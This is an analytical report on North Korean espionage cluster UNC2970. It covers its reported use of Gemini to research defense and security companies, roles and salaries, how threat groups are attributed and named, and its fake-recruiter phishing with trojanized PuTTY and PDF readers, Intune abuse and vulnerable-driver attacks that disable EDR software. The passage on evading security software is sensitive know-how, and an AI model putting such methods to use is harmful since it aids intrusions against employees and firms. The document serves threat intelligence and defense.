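# North Korean group UNC2970's use of Gemini to profile defense and security targets

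## Who UNC2970 is and how Google tracks it

UNC2970 is a North Korean espionage group whose operators pose as corporate recruiters. In February 2026, Google reported that the group had used its Gemini AI model to research defense and cybersecurity companies, their technical jobs and the salaries for those jobs. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly report on how hackers misuse AI, covers the finding in one paragraph.

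Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) is the Google unit that tracks hackers. Google formed it by combining Mandiant, a security firm that investigates break-ins, with its own Threat Analysis Group (TAG). Most of what the public knows about UNC2970 comes from Mandiant, which has tracked the group since 2021.

The group's approach has changed little in that time. An operator adopts a persona (a false identity), usually that of a recruiter for a well-known company, and starts a conversation with an employee of the target organization. After some friendly exchanges, the operator sends a phishing lure, a message or document meant to make the target open a file, follow a link or give up a password. UNC2970's lures are mostly job descriptions. Opening one as instructed starts a chain of programs that ends by installing a backdoor, malware that gives the attacker continuing remote access to the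 computer. The operators first have to decide whom to approach and which job would tempt that person. Much of the information they use is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which anyone can gather from job adverts, company pages and professional networks.

### How analysts build a cluster

Investigators rarely learn which individuals carried out a computer intrusion, so they work from traces: the malware, the servers it contacted, and the way the intruders moved around once inside. When the traces of two intrusions match, analysts put both into one cluster. In their Mandiant guide *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, Collier and Ronis (2023) call this tactical attribution. They describe two higher levels, first a profile of the actor's skills and motives, and then an identity, which may be a person's name or only the government that benefits. An attacker can swap a server in an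 afternoon, but custom-built malware and working habits are much harder to change, so a match in those is stronger evidence of a link.

"UNC" is short for "uncategorized". Mandiant opens an UNC cluster when it sees activity worth tracking but lacks the evidence to attribute it to a known group. Each cluster has an anchor, often from a single incident. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2023* (2023), the firm's yearly review of its cases, gives the example of a malware sample that connects to a domain the attacker controls. Analysts add later intrusions as they find links. If they learn enough about the cluster, Mandiant may promote it to a numbered group, with the prefix FIN for financially motivated criminals or APT ("advanced persistent threat") for groups that mainly spy. In August 2022, for example, Mandiant promoted UNC788 to APT42, an Iranian espionage group.

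A cluster can also merge into another. After the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, in which hackers reached many organizations through one software supplier, Mandiant published its first findings under the label UNC2452 and only many months later merged that cluster into APT29, a Russian group. Collier and Ronis defend the practice because it gives defenders the technical details at once and lets analysts take their time working out who was responsible.

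In 2022 Mandiant described a job-themed phishing operation that it tracked as UNC4034. It later found that UNC4034 shared infrastructure, tools and methods with UNC2970, and merged UNC4034 into UNC2970, according to its report *Stealing the LIGHTSHOW (Part One)* (2023).

Google also sometimes separates activity that may well come from the same people. In a 2025 campaign, callers tricked employees into giving access to company data, and the same companies received extortion notes much later. GTIG tracks the theft as UNC6040 and the extortion as UNC6240 because of the time gap, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). An UNC number identifies a body of related activity, so the number of clusters doesn't reliably show how many teams are behind them.

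### UNC2970 and Temp.Hermit

Mandiant's account of March 2023 followed intrusions at American and European media organizations and an attack on a US technology company in which it believed the group was after security researchers. Mandiant wrote that it suspected "with high confidence" that UNC2970 was UNC577, an older North Korean cluster active since at least 2013. UNC577 is better known as Temp.Hermit. ("TEMP" was Mandiant's earlier prefix for what it now calls an UNC, so even the older name began as a provisional one.)

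*Suspected Attribution*, a Google Threat Intelligence help page for customers, uses "confirmed" for full confidence that activity belongs to a named group, "suspected" for moderate or high confidence, and "possible association" for low confidence. Several overlaps in good data can justify "suspected", but a single overlap, or a resemblance in methods that many hackers use, justifies only "possible association". If Mandiant used "suspected" the same way in 2023, the link to Temp.Hermit was at the upper end of that level. Mandiant kept the clusters separate.

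Much of the published evidence is shared code. Some of the malware in UNC2970's operations shares code with several of UNC577's tools. But Mandiant also believes that UNC577 shares code, and sometimes complete tools, with other North Korean groups. Shared code is therefore strong evidence that the operators work for North Korea and weaker evidence about which North Korean unit employs them. Collier and Ronis warn against conflating these two judgments, because an analyst may be very sure of the sponsoring state and much less sure of the particular actor.

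The victims' locations fit the link less well. *An Offer You Can Refuse* (Galli, Ion and colleagues, 2024), Mandiant's next long report on the group, lists victims in nine countries or territories: the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Cyprus, Sweden, Germany, Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia. South Korea is missing, although Mandiant had written a year earlier that UNC577 mainly targets South Korean organizations. This may reflect a division of labor among North Korean hackers, or it may only reflect where Mandiant has customers, since a firm that learns of attacks largely from its own investigations will miss many others.

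### Lazarus Group, Diamond Sleet and Operation Dream Job

Three other names often turn up beside UNC2970, and none of them is an exact synonym.

"Lazarus Group" is the loosest label. *Not So Lazarus* (Barnhart, Cantos and colleagues, 2022), Mandiant's attempt to match hacking groups to North Korean government offices, reports that writers apply it to at least three groups that Mandiant tracks separately: Temp.Hermit; APT38, which robs banks; and Andariel, which targets military and government personnel as well as foreign companies. Some writers use it for every North Korean hacking group. It most often refers to Temp.Hermit, so calling UNC2970 "Lazarus" is not wrong for anyone who accepts Mandiant's link between UNC2970 and Temp.Hermit, but the label conveys little more than that the group is North Korean.

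Diamond Sleet is Microsoft's name for a group that it called ZINC until 2023. Mandiant noted that UNC2970's WhatsApp conversations with targets overlapped with Microsoft's published account of ZINC. Both companies had also examined malware hidden in a remote-desktop viewer, but Mandiant noted that its sample contacted the attackers as soon as the victim launched it, while the one Microsoft described required further action from the victim.

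Operation Dream Job is the name for a series of attacks that begin with a fake job offer, rather than for a group. Google's TAG and the security firms Proofpoint and ClearSky each published reports on these attacks, and Mandiant found "multiple overlaps" between those reports and UNC2970's phishing. UNC2970 probably carried out some of the attacks they described, but not necessarily all of them.

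Mismatches between security companies' names for hacking groups are common. The companies have each developed their own attribution methods and catalogs of names (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025), and each sees a different subset of attacks. MITRE ATT&CK, a public reference work on hackers' methods, lists names as "associated" with a group on a best-effort basis and cautions that organizations may disagree about specific activity. Mandiant's *Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023* (Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) similarly lists public names next to Mandiant's own designations, with a note that "an exact match is unlikely".

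UNC2970's place in the North Korean state is a further inference, based on its link to Temp.Hermit. In 2022 Barnhart and colleagues judged that most of the country's hacking came from the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence service, and that Temp.Hermit probably answered to Lab 110, a hacking unit in the bureau's third section. A year later Mandiant still placed Temp.Hermit in the bureau but dropped the sections from its chart because operators moved so freely between tasks; Barnhart and colleagues thought that some groups might even share workstations. Their 2023 list of the most prevalent groups has no entry for UNC2970. The bureau has since changed its name to GRIB, according to *Beyond Lazarus*, a September 2026 study by the French security firm Sekoia and Kudelski Security. *Beyond Lazarus* interprets the constant reorganization as a deliberate way to keep the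 agencies competing for Kim Jong Un's favor and make it harder for foreign governments to assign blame. It also divides the old Lazarus label into six clusters, including Temp.Hermit, as Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's Lazarus Operates Through Six Distinct Cyber Clusters* reported.

### From "suspected" to "government-backed"

Google's description of UNC2970 has shifted over three years.

| Date and source | Link to North Korea | Link to Temp.Hermit |
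|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Mandiant | "suspected North Korean espionage group" | Suspected, with high confidence, to be the same actor |
| September 2024, Galli and colleagues | "suspected to have a North Korea nexus" | Activities "overlap" |
| February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group | "North Korean government-backed actor" | No mention |

On North Korea the wording hardened. On Temp.Hermit it softened in 2024, and in 2026 Google left the older group out.

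Google published no new evidence for the stronger phrase "government-backed". Its paragraph on UNC2970 does not compare malware, identify shared servers or cite a government's findings. Google may have evidence it has not released, but some of the change seems to be a matter of vocabulary. "Government-backed" was TAG's standard term well before GTIG existed. *How we're protecting users from government-backed attacks from North Korea* (Weidemann, 2023) used it for a different North Korean group. Mandiant's earlier hedging was also inconsistent, since the full title of its March 2023 post included "North Korea's UNC2970" while the text said "suspected".

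Still, it is reasonable to read "government-backed" as Google's settled view of UNC2970, because Google Threat Intelligence Group hedged elsewhere in the February 2026 report where it had doubts. It called one cluster "unattributed" and described other activity as only "likely associated" with the Chinese group APT41. The change in wording is not new evidence, however. The Hacker News (2026) used the looser "North Korea-linked" in its article on the Gemini finding.

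### The naming system of July 2026

Google agreed to buy Mandiant in 2022 for $5.4 billion, and The Stack reported that Google had two sets of names for hackers for the next four years. It had two sets because its teams could see different activity. TAG had followed North Korean hackers for more than a decade to protect Google and its users, while Mandiant worked from its clients' networks. When Mandiant published on a North Korean group that it called APT43, Weidemann explained that TAG saw only a subset of the same activity and tracked that subset as ARCHIPELAGO. Hacker groups had still more names outside Google. SecurityWeek's *Google Adopts New Threat Actor Naming System* lists thirteen other names for Sandworm, a Russian group that Google had been calling APT44.

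On July 24, 2026, Google began replacing both sets with two-word names (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). The first word identifies the group and, where possible, echoes a name already in public use. Otherwise, Google generates a word at random and its analysts vet it. The second word gives the group's origin or type: NEPTUNE for North Korea, CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, RELIC for Russia and COMET for cybercriminals. Google started with several dozen of the most active groups and said it would rename others over time. It kept the UNC label for clusters "in the early stages of investigation".

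On July 30, Google added a table of new names for 36 groups, four of them North Korean. Temp.Hermit became HERMIT NEPTUNE. UNC2970 is not in the table, and Google does not appear to have published a new name for it by early December 2026. Its UNC number alone does not explain the omission, because four of the renamed groups had UNC numbers too, including UNC1069, a North Korean cluster that targets cryptocurrency firms and is now MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Google has also tracked UNC2970 for five years, so its investigation is hardly in the early stages. Google may not have renamed it yet, or may have merged it into HERMIT NEPTUNE without saying so. The table lists only a selection of groups, so UNC2970's absence is not conclusive evidence of either.

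A NEPTUNE name would not by itself show that Google had become more certain. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026), a November article based on Google's findings, still described MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE as a "suspected" North Korean cluster.

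## What Google reported in February 2026

On February 12, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published a five-sentence account of UNC2970's use of Gemini, a little over a hundred words long, in its report on the last quarter of 2025. In the first sentence, GTIG describes the group's habit of targeting defense and posing as recruiters. The next three contain the finding, and in the last, GTIG states that Google disabled the "assets" behind the activity.

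Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that UNC2970 used Gemini to "synthesize OSINT and profile high-value targets" for campaign planning and reconnaissance, the research that hackers do before an attack. Google's examples were searches for information on major cybersecurity and defense companies, and the mapping of "specific technical job roles and salary information". Google interpreted this research as preparation for creating tailored phishing personas and finding "soft targets", people or organizations that would be easy to compromise first.

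Google discussed UNC2970 under the heading "Phishing Augmentation", after a general description of hackers who use language models to write lures or keep up a conversation with a victim. Every use of Gemini that it attributed to UNC2970 was research, and it did not report that the group used Gemini for lures or conversations. The difference is easy to miss because, in the entry just before, Google reported that an Iranian group had asked Gemini to devise a persona from a target's biography.

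### What each kind of information could contribute

Google said the research as a whole had two purposes, building personas and choosing targets, but did not explain how any particular item would serve them. The more specific uses below are inferences from the group's record, which includes the job-themed lures described in SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Lure Critical Infrastructure Employees With Fake Jobs*.

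To "synthesize" open-source intelligence is to collect scattered public facts and condense them into something usable. A person can do this by hand, but a language model saves time. A good summary would let an operator who has never worked in the arms industry write a fake job offer that describes a company's products as an insider would. Google did not say which sources UNC2970 asked about or what Gemini returned. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that language models can help hackers identify decision-makers in the defense sector and map organizational hierarchies, but it did not attribute either activity to UNC2970.

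Google did not define "high-value targets", and in security writing a target may be a company or a person. Google's examples for UNC2970 are companies, jobs and pay. By contrast, it wrote that one Chinese group had compiled information on "specific individuals". The safest reading is that UNC2970 profiled employers and types of employee. It may also have looked up particular engineers, as its method would eventually require, but Google did not report that.

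A company can appear in a fake job offer as the victim's current employer or as the employer the "recruiter" claims to represent. Information about the current employer would show the operators which departments do work worth stealing. Information about the supposed new employer would help the fake recruiter answer a cautious candidate's questions. Google did not specify which use UNC2970 had in mind, and the same search could serve both. The cybersecurity companies could also fit either role. Mandiant believed in 2023 that the group was targeting security researchers, so their employers may have been targets, but a large security firm would also be a believable place for a technical job.

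**Technical job roles** have the most direct connection to the group's known lures, most of which are job descriptions. Knowing how real employers describe a position would help the group make a forged description look authentic. Job titles would also help it choose victims, because in a company with thousands of staff they suggest who can probably open design files or administer the network. Google's reference to soft targets loosely covers this second use, although Google did not state what makes a target soft.

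Google did not separately explain why UNC2970 researched salaries. The group presumably wanted the pay in its job offers to be attractive and believable to people at a given level.

Fake job offers explain the salary searches better than fake job applications do. Google attributed the Gemini research to UNC2970, which has a long record of posing as recruiters, and reported no connection between the group and the North Korean IT workers who apply for real jobs under false identities. Those workers have as much reason as a recruiter to know what a position pays, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has described one who ran at least 12 personas in late 2024 and sought jobs in Europe, particularly with defense and government employers.

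None of these questions would look suspicious by themselves, because job seekers, human resources departments and real recruiters ask them every day. Google said the activity "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance". The finding therefore depends heavily on Google having identified the users correctly.

### What Google left out

Google's passage on UNC2970 omits:

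- how many accounts the group used and how many prompts it entered
- the dates of the activity
- the companies, countries and people it researched
- whether Gemini refused any request, and whether its answers were accurate
- whether any attack followed
- how Google linked the accounts to UNC2970

Google published some of these details for other cases in the same report. For example, it counted more than 100,000 prompts in one model extraction campaign and wrote that one Chinese group used Gemini on several days a week. The report gives no indication of the scale of UNC2970's use, which could have been one operator working for an afternoon or a whole team working for three months.

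The timing of UNC2970's Gemini use is approximate. The report covers October to December 2025, but it also includes malware that Google first saw in September.

Google's report does not make clear whether Gemini refused any of UNC2970's requests. A later paragraph on countermeasures says that "these activities triggered Gemini's safety responses". That paragraph follows a discussion of groups that used Gemini for coding, and it may refer only to them or to every state-backed group in that part of the report. Google wrote explicitly that Gemini did not comply with some of one Chinese group's requests, but wrote nothing similar about UNC2970. Questions about salaries and job titles are ordinary, so Gemini may well have answered them.

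The largest gap in Google's account is that it doesn't say what came of UNC2970's profiling. Google wrote that in late 2025 it saw "direct and indirect links" between hackers' use of Gemini and their operations. In one case, an unattributed group used Gemini to look for email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to the same accounts. Google described no such sequence for UNC2970. The group may have been stopped before it contacted anyone, or Google may have seen an attack and not disclosed it to protect a victim or an investigation, and nothing in the report makes either explanation more likely.

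### How far outsiders can check the finding

Normally, only the user and the company that runs a chatbot have a record of their conversations. A defense contractor whose salaries UNC2970 researched with Gemini would have no trace of it in its own logs. Several security companies can examine the same piece of malware and compare their conclusions, as Mandiant and Microsoft did with the remote-desktop viewer, but they usually can't do this with chatbot conversations.

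Google released indicators of compromise (technical traces such as file fingerprints and web domains) for activity in the report, in a collection free to registered users. These can help a company find malware on its network, but they can't show what somebody asked Gemini.

The press coverage adds little independent support. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* and an article in The Hacker News, which received the report from Google, both quote the UNC2970 passage almost in full. Both outlets also obtained comments from staff at GTIG, the organization that made the finding. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told The Record that North Korea and Iran were early to adopt AI for social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), while Chinese hackers were developing various uses for AI agents.

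Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. *How we’re helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats*, a post for the Munich Security Conference that same week, summarized GTIG's work on threats to the defense sector and promoted Google's cloud and AI products to defense ministries. But admitting that North Korean spies were using Gemini is bad publicity for the product.

On balance, the basic claim is credible. Google holds the account records, its Mandiant analysts have followed UNC2970 for years, and a group that poses as recruiters would be expected to research employers. Outsiders cannot verify the attribution or estimate how much the group used Gemini.

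### The study of the defense industrial base

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026) had mentioned UNC2970's use of AI two days earlier, on February 10. It is a longer study of hacking against the defense industrial base, the companies that design, make and supply military equipment and services. It covers Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean hackers as well as criminals and politically motivated "hacktivists", so UNC2970 is a small part of it.

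According to The Hacker News, the study linked UNC2970 to Operation Dream Job and to targets in aerospace, defense and energy, and reported that the group used AI tools for reconnaissance. SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* says the tool was Gemini and that the group used it for open-source research and campaign planning. The main addition is the mention of Operation Dream Job, which Google's February 12 passage did not name. Neither article mentions a victim of the Gemini research. SecurityWeek also quoted GTIG on a group linked to Russian intelligence that used language models for reconnaissance, for basic technical questions and to create lures, but it reported only research and planning for UNC2970.

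The Google Threat Intelligence Group study covers hiring as a way into defense companies in more detail. The targeting of employees and the hiring process is one of its main themes, and press accounts describe several forms of such targeting.

| Hackers | Part they play | Method |
|---|---|---|
| UNC2970 (North Korea) | Recruiter | Offers a job to an employee of the target |
| North Korean IT workers | Applicant | Get hired under false identities, and sometimes steal data |
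| UNC1549 (Iran) | Employer | Sets up fake job descriptions, application portals and surveys |
| UNC6446 (Iran) | Provider of job-hunting tools | Spreads malware through résumé-building and personality-test applications |

UNC1549's fake portals imitated aerospace, technology and thermal-imaging companies, including drone makers. GTIG thought the portals were probably aimed at people interested in working for major defense contractors. *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that Mandiant had been responding to UNC1549's campaigns against aerospace and defense organizations since mid-2024. The Hacker News compared the group's methods to those of Operation Dream Job, so a fake job offer is weak evidence that the sender is North Korean.

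Chinese hackers also approached employees, but mostly without offering them jobs. The Hacker News reported that a group called APT5 sent tailored phishing lures to current and former staff of major aerospace and defense contractors. CybersecAsia's *Defense industrial bases face evolving cyber threats in 2026* (2026) describes Chinese lures about industry events, training and local community activities, sent to both personal and work accounts.

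These approaches are hard for an employer to detect. People usually keep a job search from their employer, so they read the offer in a personal email account or on a professional network, often on their own device. Page (2026) reported in *Battlefield innovation drives surge in cyber attacks on defence contractors*, from an advance copy of the study, that much of this activity takes place where company security teams are not monitoring. An employer also can't see the questions UNC2970's operators ask Gemini as they prepare, and it may not see their first messages to its engineer.

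Luke McNamara, GTIG's deputy chief analyst, drew a similar conclusion in Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption*. He considered an engineer's personal LinkedIn profile as much a part of the attack surface (everything an attacker might try to exploit) as the corporate firewall. He also warned that hackers go after startups with niche products, though defense contractors assume they pursue only the largest firms. Google's passage on UNC2970 mentions only "major" companies, but this is weak evidence that smaller firms were spared, because a major company may have been the fake employer rather than the target.

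### Errors in the coverage

Phillips (2026) made the most serious mistake by calling UNC2970 "Chinese-linked" in *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies*, an Epoch Times article of February 17. Google called the group North Korean in its February 12 report, as Mandiant had since 2023. Phillips then discussed North Korea separately, with examples involving its IT workers, including the theft of sensitive data from a California defense company that was developing AI. A reader would conclude that the fake employees were North Korean and the fake recruiters Chinese.

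The mistake may have come from the study's emphasis on China. GTIG found that Chinese groups had carried out more espionage against defense and aerospace companies over the previous two years than any other state's groups, and Phillips led with that finding. The blog Awesome Capital reposted Phillips's article the same day, with credit to The Epoch Times, and on February 20 the blog post *Google report* (2026) repeated the "China-linked" label. Neither site adds evidence for the label.

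A second error appears in TinyFish's *North Korea's AI Recon* (2026), a one-paragraph summary dated February 13, which calls the case the first confirmed use of commercial AI by state-linked hackers for "targeting intelligence". Only the detail about this particular group was new. Google had described similar misuse of Gemini in January 2025, and Lazzaro (2025) discussed the risk of AI-assisted hacking and espionage in Fortune by the end of that month. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran and China "continue to misuse Gemini" at every stage of their operations, including reconnaissance. The Record reported that the February findings mirrored much of what other AI companies had reported over two years.

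Other articles named the right group but overstated the finding. Morris wrote in *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups for Recon* that UNC2970 built detailed profiles of defense and cybersecurity professionals for Operation Dream Job. The February 12 passage mentions neither the operation nor profiles of individual professionals, though this is a plausible guess about where the research was heading. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* says the group was planning attacks on "cybersecurity defense companies", which merges two industries. It also introduces UNC2970 with a sentence about North Koreans who got hired under false identities, although the group is known for posing as recruiters.

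Google wrote that hackers who adopt these tools "can move" from reconnaissance to active targeting faster and on a broader scale. The Record reported this as something that had already happened, writing that Gemini "has allowed" them to do so. Google published no measurement of speed or scale for any of the groups, and it did not report that UNC2970's research had led to active targeting.

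## Fake recruiters and security researchers, 2022 to 2023

Mandiant's two-part report of March 2023 describes how UNC2970 was using what it knew about people's jobs well before it searched with Gemini. The campaign against the US technology company and the media organizations began in June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the operators presumably did their early research and writing without a chatbot.

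### The recruiter

Until then UNC2970 had mostly sent its job offers by email. In the new campaign it messaged people on LinkedIn from fake recruiter accounts modeled on real users. Mandiant called the accounts "well designed and professionally curated" and wrote that the group copied real people to build rapport and make a conversation more likely. A cautious target who searched for the recruiter's name would probably also find a real person's work history.

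Once a target replied, the operators tried to move the conversation from LinkedIn, which looks for fake accounts and deletes them, to WhatsApp. They sent the lure over WhatsApp or by email.

In a September report on ZINC, whose activity overlaps with UNC2970's, Microsoft (2022) described the same routine. Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn found fake recruiters who claimed to work for technology, defense and entertainment companies. They mainly approached engineers and technical support staff in Britain, India and the United States, tailored their messages to each target's profession, and encouraged targets to apply for jobs at one of several real companies. In a November summary of a joint talk with LinkedIn, Microsoft (2022) counted 125 targeted victims in 34 countries. Mandiant gave no comparable figure for UNC2970, and some of ZINC's victims may not have been targeted by UNC2970.

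### The skills test

Most of the lures were Word documents containing a job description. Mandiant saw the group tailor these descriptions to specific targets, and according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it still did so in 2024. One lure, described in Vumetric's *Security researchers targeted with new malware via job offers on LinkedIn* (2023), impersonated The New York Times, which suited a campaign against media organizations. That document was built to download another program from a website the attackers had hijacked.

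Other victims received a skills test. *It's Time to PuTTY! DPRK Job Opportunity Phishing via WhatsApp* (Maclachlan, Potaczek and colleagues, 2022) describes one such case at a media company. An operator emailed an employee about a job at Amazon, continued the conversation over WhatsApp and then sent an "assessment". The package held a text file with a server's address and login details, and a copy of PuTTY, a free program that administrators use to log in to remote computers. The copy worked normally but contained added code that installed a backdoor when the candidate tried to connect to the listed server. In a second version, the code ran after the candidate entered a username and password, whether or not the login succeeded.

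Maclachlan and colleagues thought the group added these conditions to avoid installing its malware unnecessarily. Microsoft saw them as a way around conventional defenses, since anyone who starts the program without the instructions sees only a working copy of PuTTY. The pretext of a test makes the extra steps seem natural, because a candidate expects to run unfamiliar software and follow instructions exactly.

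The pretext works only if the test fits the person's job. An engineer who logs in to servers every day would not be surprised to receive PuTTY, but a reporter might be. Microsoft found that ZINC matched the malware to the target, sending terminal programs like PuTTY to IT service providers, and fake job offers with a doctored PDF reader to media and defense companies. This is the clearest evidence of how knowing a person's occupation helped the attackers. It concerns ZINC, but the link to UNC2970 is close here because the server address in Microsoft's example is the one Maclachlan and colleagues found.

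The group also circulated several versions of the test. VirusTotal (2022), a Google-owned service where people upload suspicious files, searched its collection for similar packages and found five more, uploaded between June and September 2022. Two were in the names of Dell and IBM. Two others had generic file names but carried an Amazon label inside. VirusTotal concluded that the operators had reused the label in different campaigns, though the packages may have been Amazon tests for different positions.

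A fake recruiter for Meta sent an employee of a Spanish aerospace company two simple programming exercises. The first displayed only the words "Hello, World!" and the second printed a well-known sequence of numbers. The employee ran both on a company device, which gave the attackers access to the company's network. The security firm ESET, which investigated the attack, attributed it to Lazarus but did not link it to UNC2970 specifically.

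The victim at the media company made the same mistake by opening WhatsApp's web version on a work computer. Mandiant was monitoring that computer, noticed the file and isolated the machine before the intruders could do anything more. Mandiant would probably never have heard about someone who took the test on a home laptop, so this approach may have led straight into an employer's network less often than its cases suggest.

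In at least one case, UNC2970 kept chatting with a victim after the malware had run and security software had detected it, and asked for screenshots of the detection. Mandiant did not say whether the victim sent any or why the operators wanted them. Such a screenshot usually shows which product detected the malware and what it flagged, which would help an attacker who planned to try again.

### Inside the company's network

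If nobody intervened, the intruders installed a backdoor and then added other tools as needed. Mandiant found one that took a screenshot every three seconds, one that recorded keystrokes and clipboard contents, and one that relayed the attackers' traffic through the infected computer. A second, larger backdoor accepted at least 49 commands, which let the intruders copy files, change firewall settings, interfere with other programs and erase the malware's traces.

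In at least one intrusion, they also used the victim company's Microsoft Intune, a service that IT departments use to install programs and settings on employees' computers. From an account they had already compromised, the intruders used Intune to run a malicious script on various machines, then deleted the instruction. This let them infect the computers of employees who had never spoken to a recruiter. The script installed a small program that surveyed the computer and downloaded more code, which Mandiant could not recover. Mandiant suspected that the intruders chose Intune because the company had no virtual private network through which to reach remote machines.

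Mandiant's *Stealing the LIGHTSHOW (Part Two)* (2023) describes how UNC2970 tried to evade security software. Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches each computer for suspicious behavior and relies on functions deep inside the operating system. Drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware, have access to the same part of the system. UNC2970 installed a genuine driver with a known flaw on the victim's computer, then used the flaw to alter the functions that EDR software relies on. Mandiant found traces of this on most of the computers that the group had compromised first.

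Mandiant called the tool an advance in North Korea's ability to avoid detection, though the underlying method was not new and financially motivated criminals used it too. An existing toolkit for this kind of attack includes two of the flawed drivers that UNC2970 used in 2022, made by Dell and ENE Technology, so the group did not have to find those weaknesses itself.

### Security researchers as targets

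Mandiant wrote that it "suspects" UNC2970 specifically targeted security researchers at the US technology company, but it did not publish its reasons. The simplest explanation is that Mandiant knew whom the fake recruiters had contacted. If they had contacted only employees who study software flaws or malware, the choice would very likely have been deliberate.

Weidemann (2021), in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, described an earlier campaign in which North Korean hackers posed as security researchers on Twitter, LinkedIn and other platforms. They ran a blog about software flaws, which included guest posts by real researchers who did not know who ran it. After making contact, the hackers proposed a joint project and sent files containing hidden malware. Several people's computers were infected after they simply visited the blog, even though they were running fully updated versions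 of Windows and Chrome.

Google did not attribute that campaign to UNC2970, so it shows only that North Korean hackers were interested in such people. The public evidence that UNC2970 shared this interest comes from one operation, and Mandiant was inconsistent about how long the group had done so. In the first part of its report, Mandiant described the targeting of researchers as a possible "shift in strategy" or an expansion, but in the second part, published the same day, it referred to "continued targeting".

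Security researchers are useful targets because they often know about flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed, and an attacker who reads their files can exploit those flaws. Their computers may also hold attack tools, malware samples and notes on how security products detect intruders. An attacker can also use a researcher's account to approach other researchers, who would trust a message from a colleague.

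More specifically, Mandiant suggested that targeting researchers could help UNC2970 expand its collection of vulnerable drivers. While studying the group, Mandiant found an unreported flaw in a driver that UNC2970 already had. It judged that the hackers did not know about the flaw, and notified the affected organization. If a researcher had found the flaw first and UNC2970 had stolen their notes, the group would have had another way to use that driver to blind security software.

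Posing as a recruiter takes less expertise than posing as a security researcher, because candidates don't generally expect a recruiter to understand the technical details of their work. In 2021 the hackers, posing as researchers, posted a video of a supposedly successful attack on Windows Defender, and commenters soon noticed that it was faked.

Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) reported new attacks, probably by the same Twitter impostors. The hackers talked to one researcher for months before sending a malicious file. They had also published a free tool for researchers that could secretly download and run other code. Google again did not name UNC2970.

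### Research before and after the infection

Before contacting targets in this campaign, UNC2970 could rely mostly on public information about people and their jobs. After infecting a computer, the group collected details about it that job adverts and LinkedIn profiles don't contain. For example, the doctored remote-desktop viewer installed a program that reported the machine's name, Windows version, network address and running programs.

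Some of the group's later tools depended on such details. One unlocked its contents only on a computer with a particular manufacturer, model and firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine). Mandiant concluded that UNC2970 had built each copy after examining the victim's computer. The tool that attacked EDR software ran fully only on a computer with a specific name. Analysts could not simply run either file on another machine to see what it did.

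| Information | Likely source | Use in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real people's careers | LinkedIn | Recruiter accounts |
| The target's job | LinkedIn and company pages | Choice of job description or test |
| Why security software raised an alarm | The victim's screenshots, if sent | Probably a second attempt |
| Hardware and firmware details | The infected computer | Tying malware to that machine |
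| Computer name | The infected computer | Tying the tool against EDR software to that machine |

The Gemini searches that Google reported in February 2026 all belong to the stage before contact.

### What a chatbot could speed up

A chatbot could help research companies, write job descriptions, explain what a particular kind of engineer does, and suggest a test that such an engineer would find normal. UNC2970 did all of this without one in 2022, so a chatbot would save it time and let it approach more people than a small team could if it wrote every message itself.

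A language model may save UNC2970 the most work in its conversations with targets, though Google Threat Intelligence Group did not report that UNC2970 used Gemini this way. UNC2970's method depends on long, friendly exchanges, and a model that replies promptly in fluent English would let one operator keep many of them going at once.

However, a chatbot working from public information could not supply what UNC2970 took from infected computers, such as a machine's firmware version or the reason security software had blocked a file. Nor could it provide the compromised account that UNC2970 used to reach Intune. It could write a convincing recruiter's biography, but the operators would still need a LinkedIn account that LinkedIn did not delete and a victim willing to run the test on a work computer.

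AI can now help write malware as well. Check Point Research found that Konni, another group linked to North Korea, had used an AI-written backdoor in a campaign that appeared to target engineering teams. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' "industrial-scale application" of generative models, including to find software flaws. An AI agent with access to an infected computer could also collect the machine's details without an operator typing each command, but someone would first have to get the agent onto that computer.

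## Job offers to aerospace, energy and drone firms, 2024 to 2025

In June 2024, two years after UNC2970 began approaching media and technology companies with fake jobs, an operator posing as a recruiter offered someone a vice presidency at BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer. The operator exchanged emails and WhatsApp messages with the victim, then sent a password-protected archive over WhatsApp. The archive contained a job description and a program for reading it. When the victim opened the document, a backdoor that Mandiant calls MISTPEN started running. Mandiant's monitoring service detected the intrusion, and Galli and colleagues described it that September.

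They did not name the victim or say what the intruders took, and the victim's industry is not entirely clear. They wrote that the malware in the archive was "targeting a multinational energy company", which most naturally means the victim worked for one. SecurityWeek took the energy company to be the supposed employer in another fake advert. Both readings may be right, because later that month Mandiant found more lures, some in the name of an energy company. If the victim did work in energy, UNC2970 was offering an arms industry job to someone outside that industry, which would help explain how it edited the advert.

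### How opening the file installed the backdoor

UNC2970 encrypted the job description and MISTPEN together in a single file named as a PDF. Ordinary PDF readers could not open it, so the victim had to use the one in the archive, a doctored copy of the open-source reader SumatraPDF. Mandiant did not publish the recruiter's instructions, but thought the recruiter had probably told the victim to use the enclosed program.

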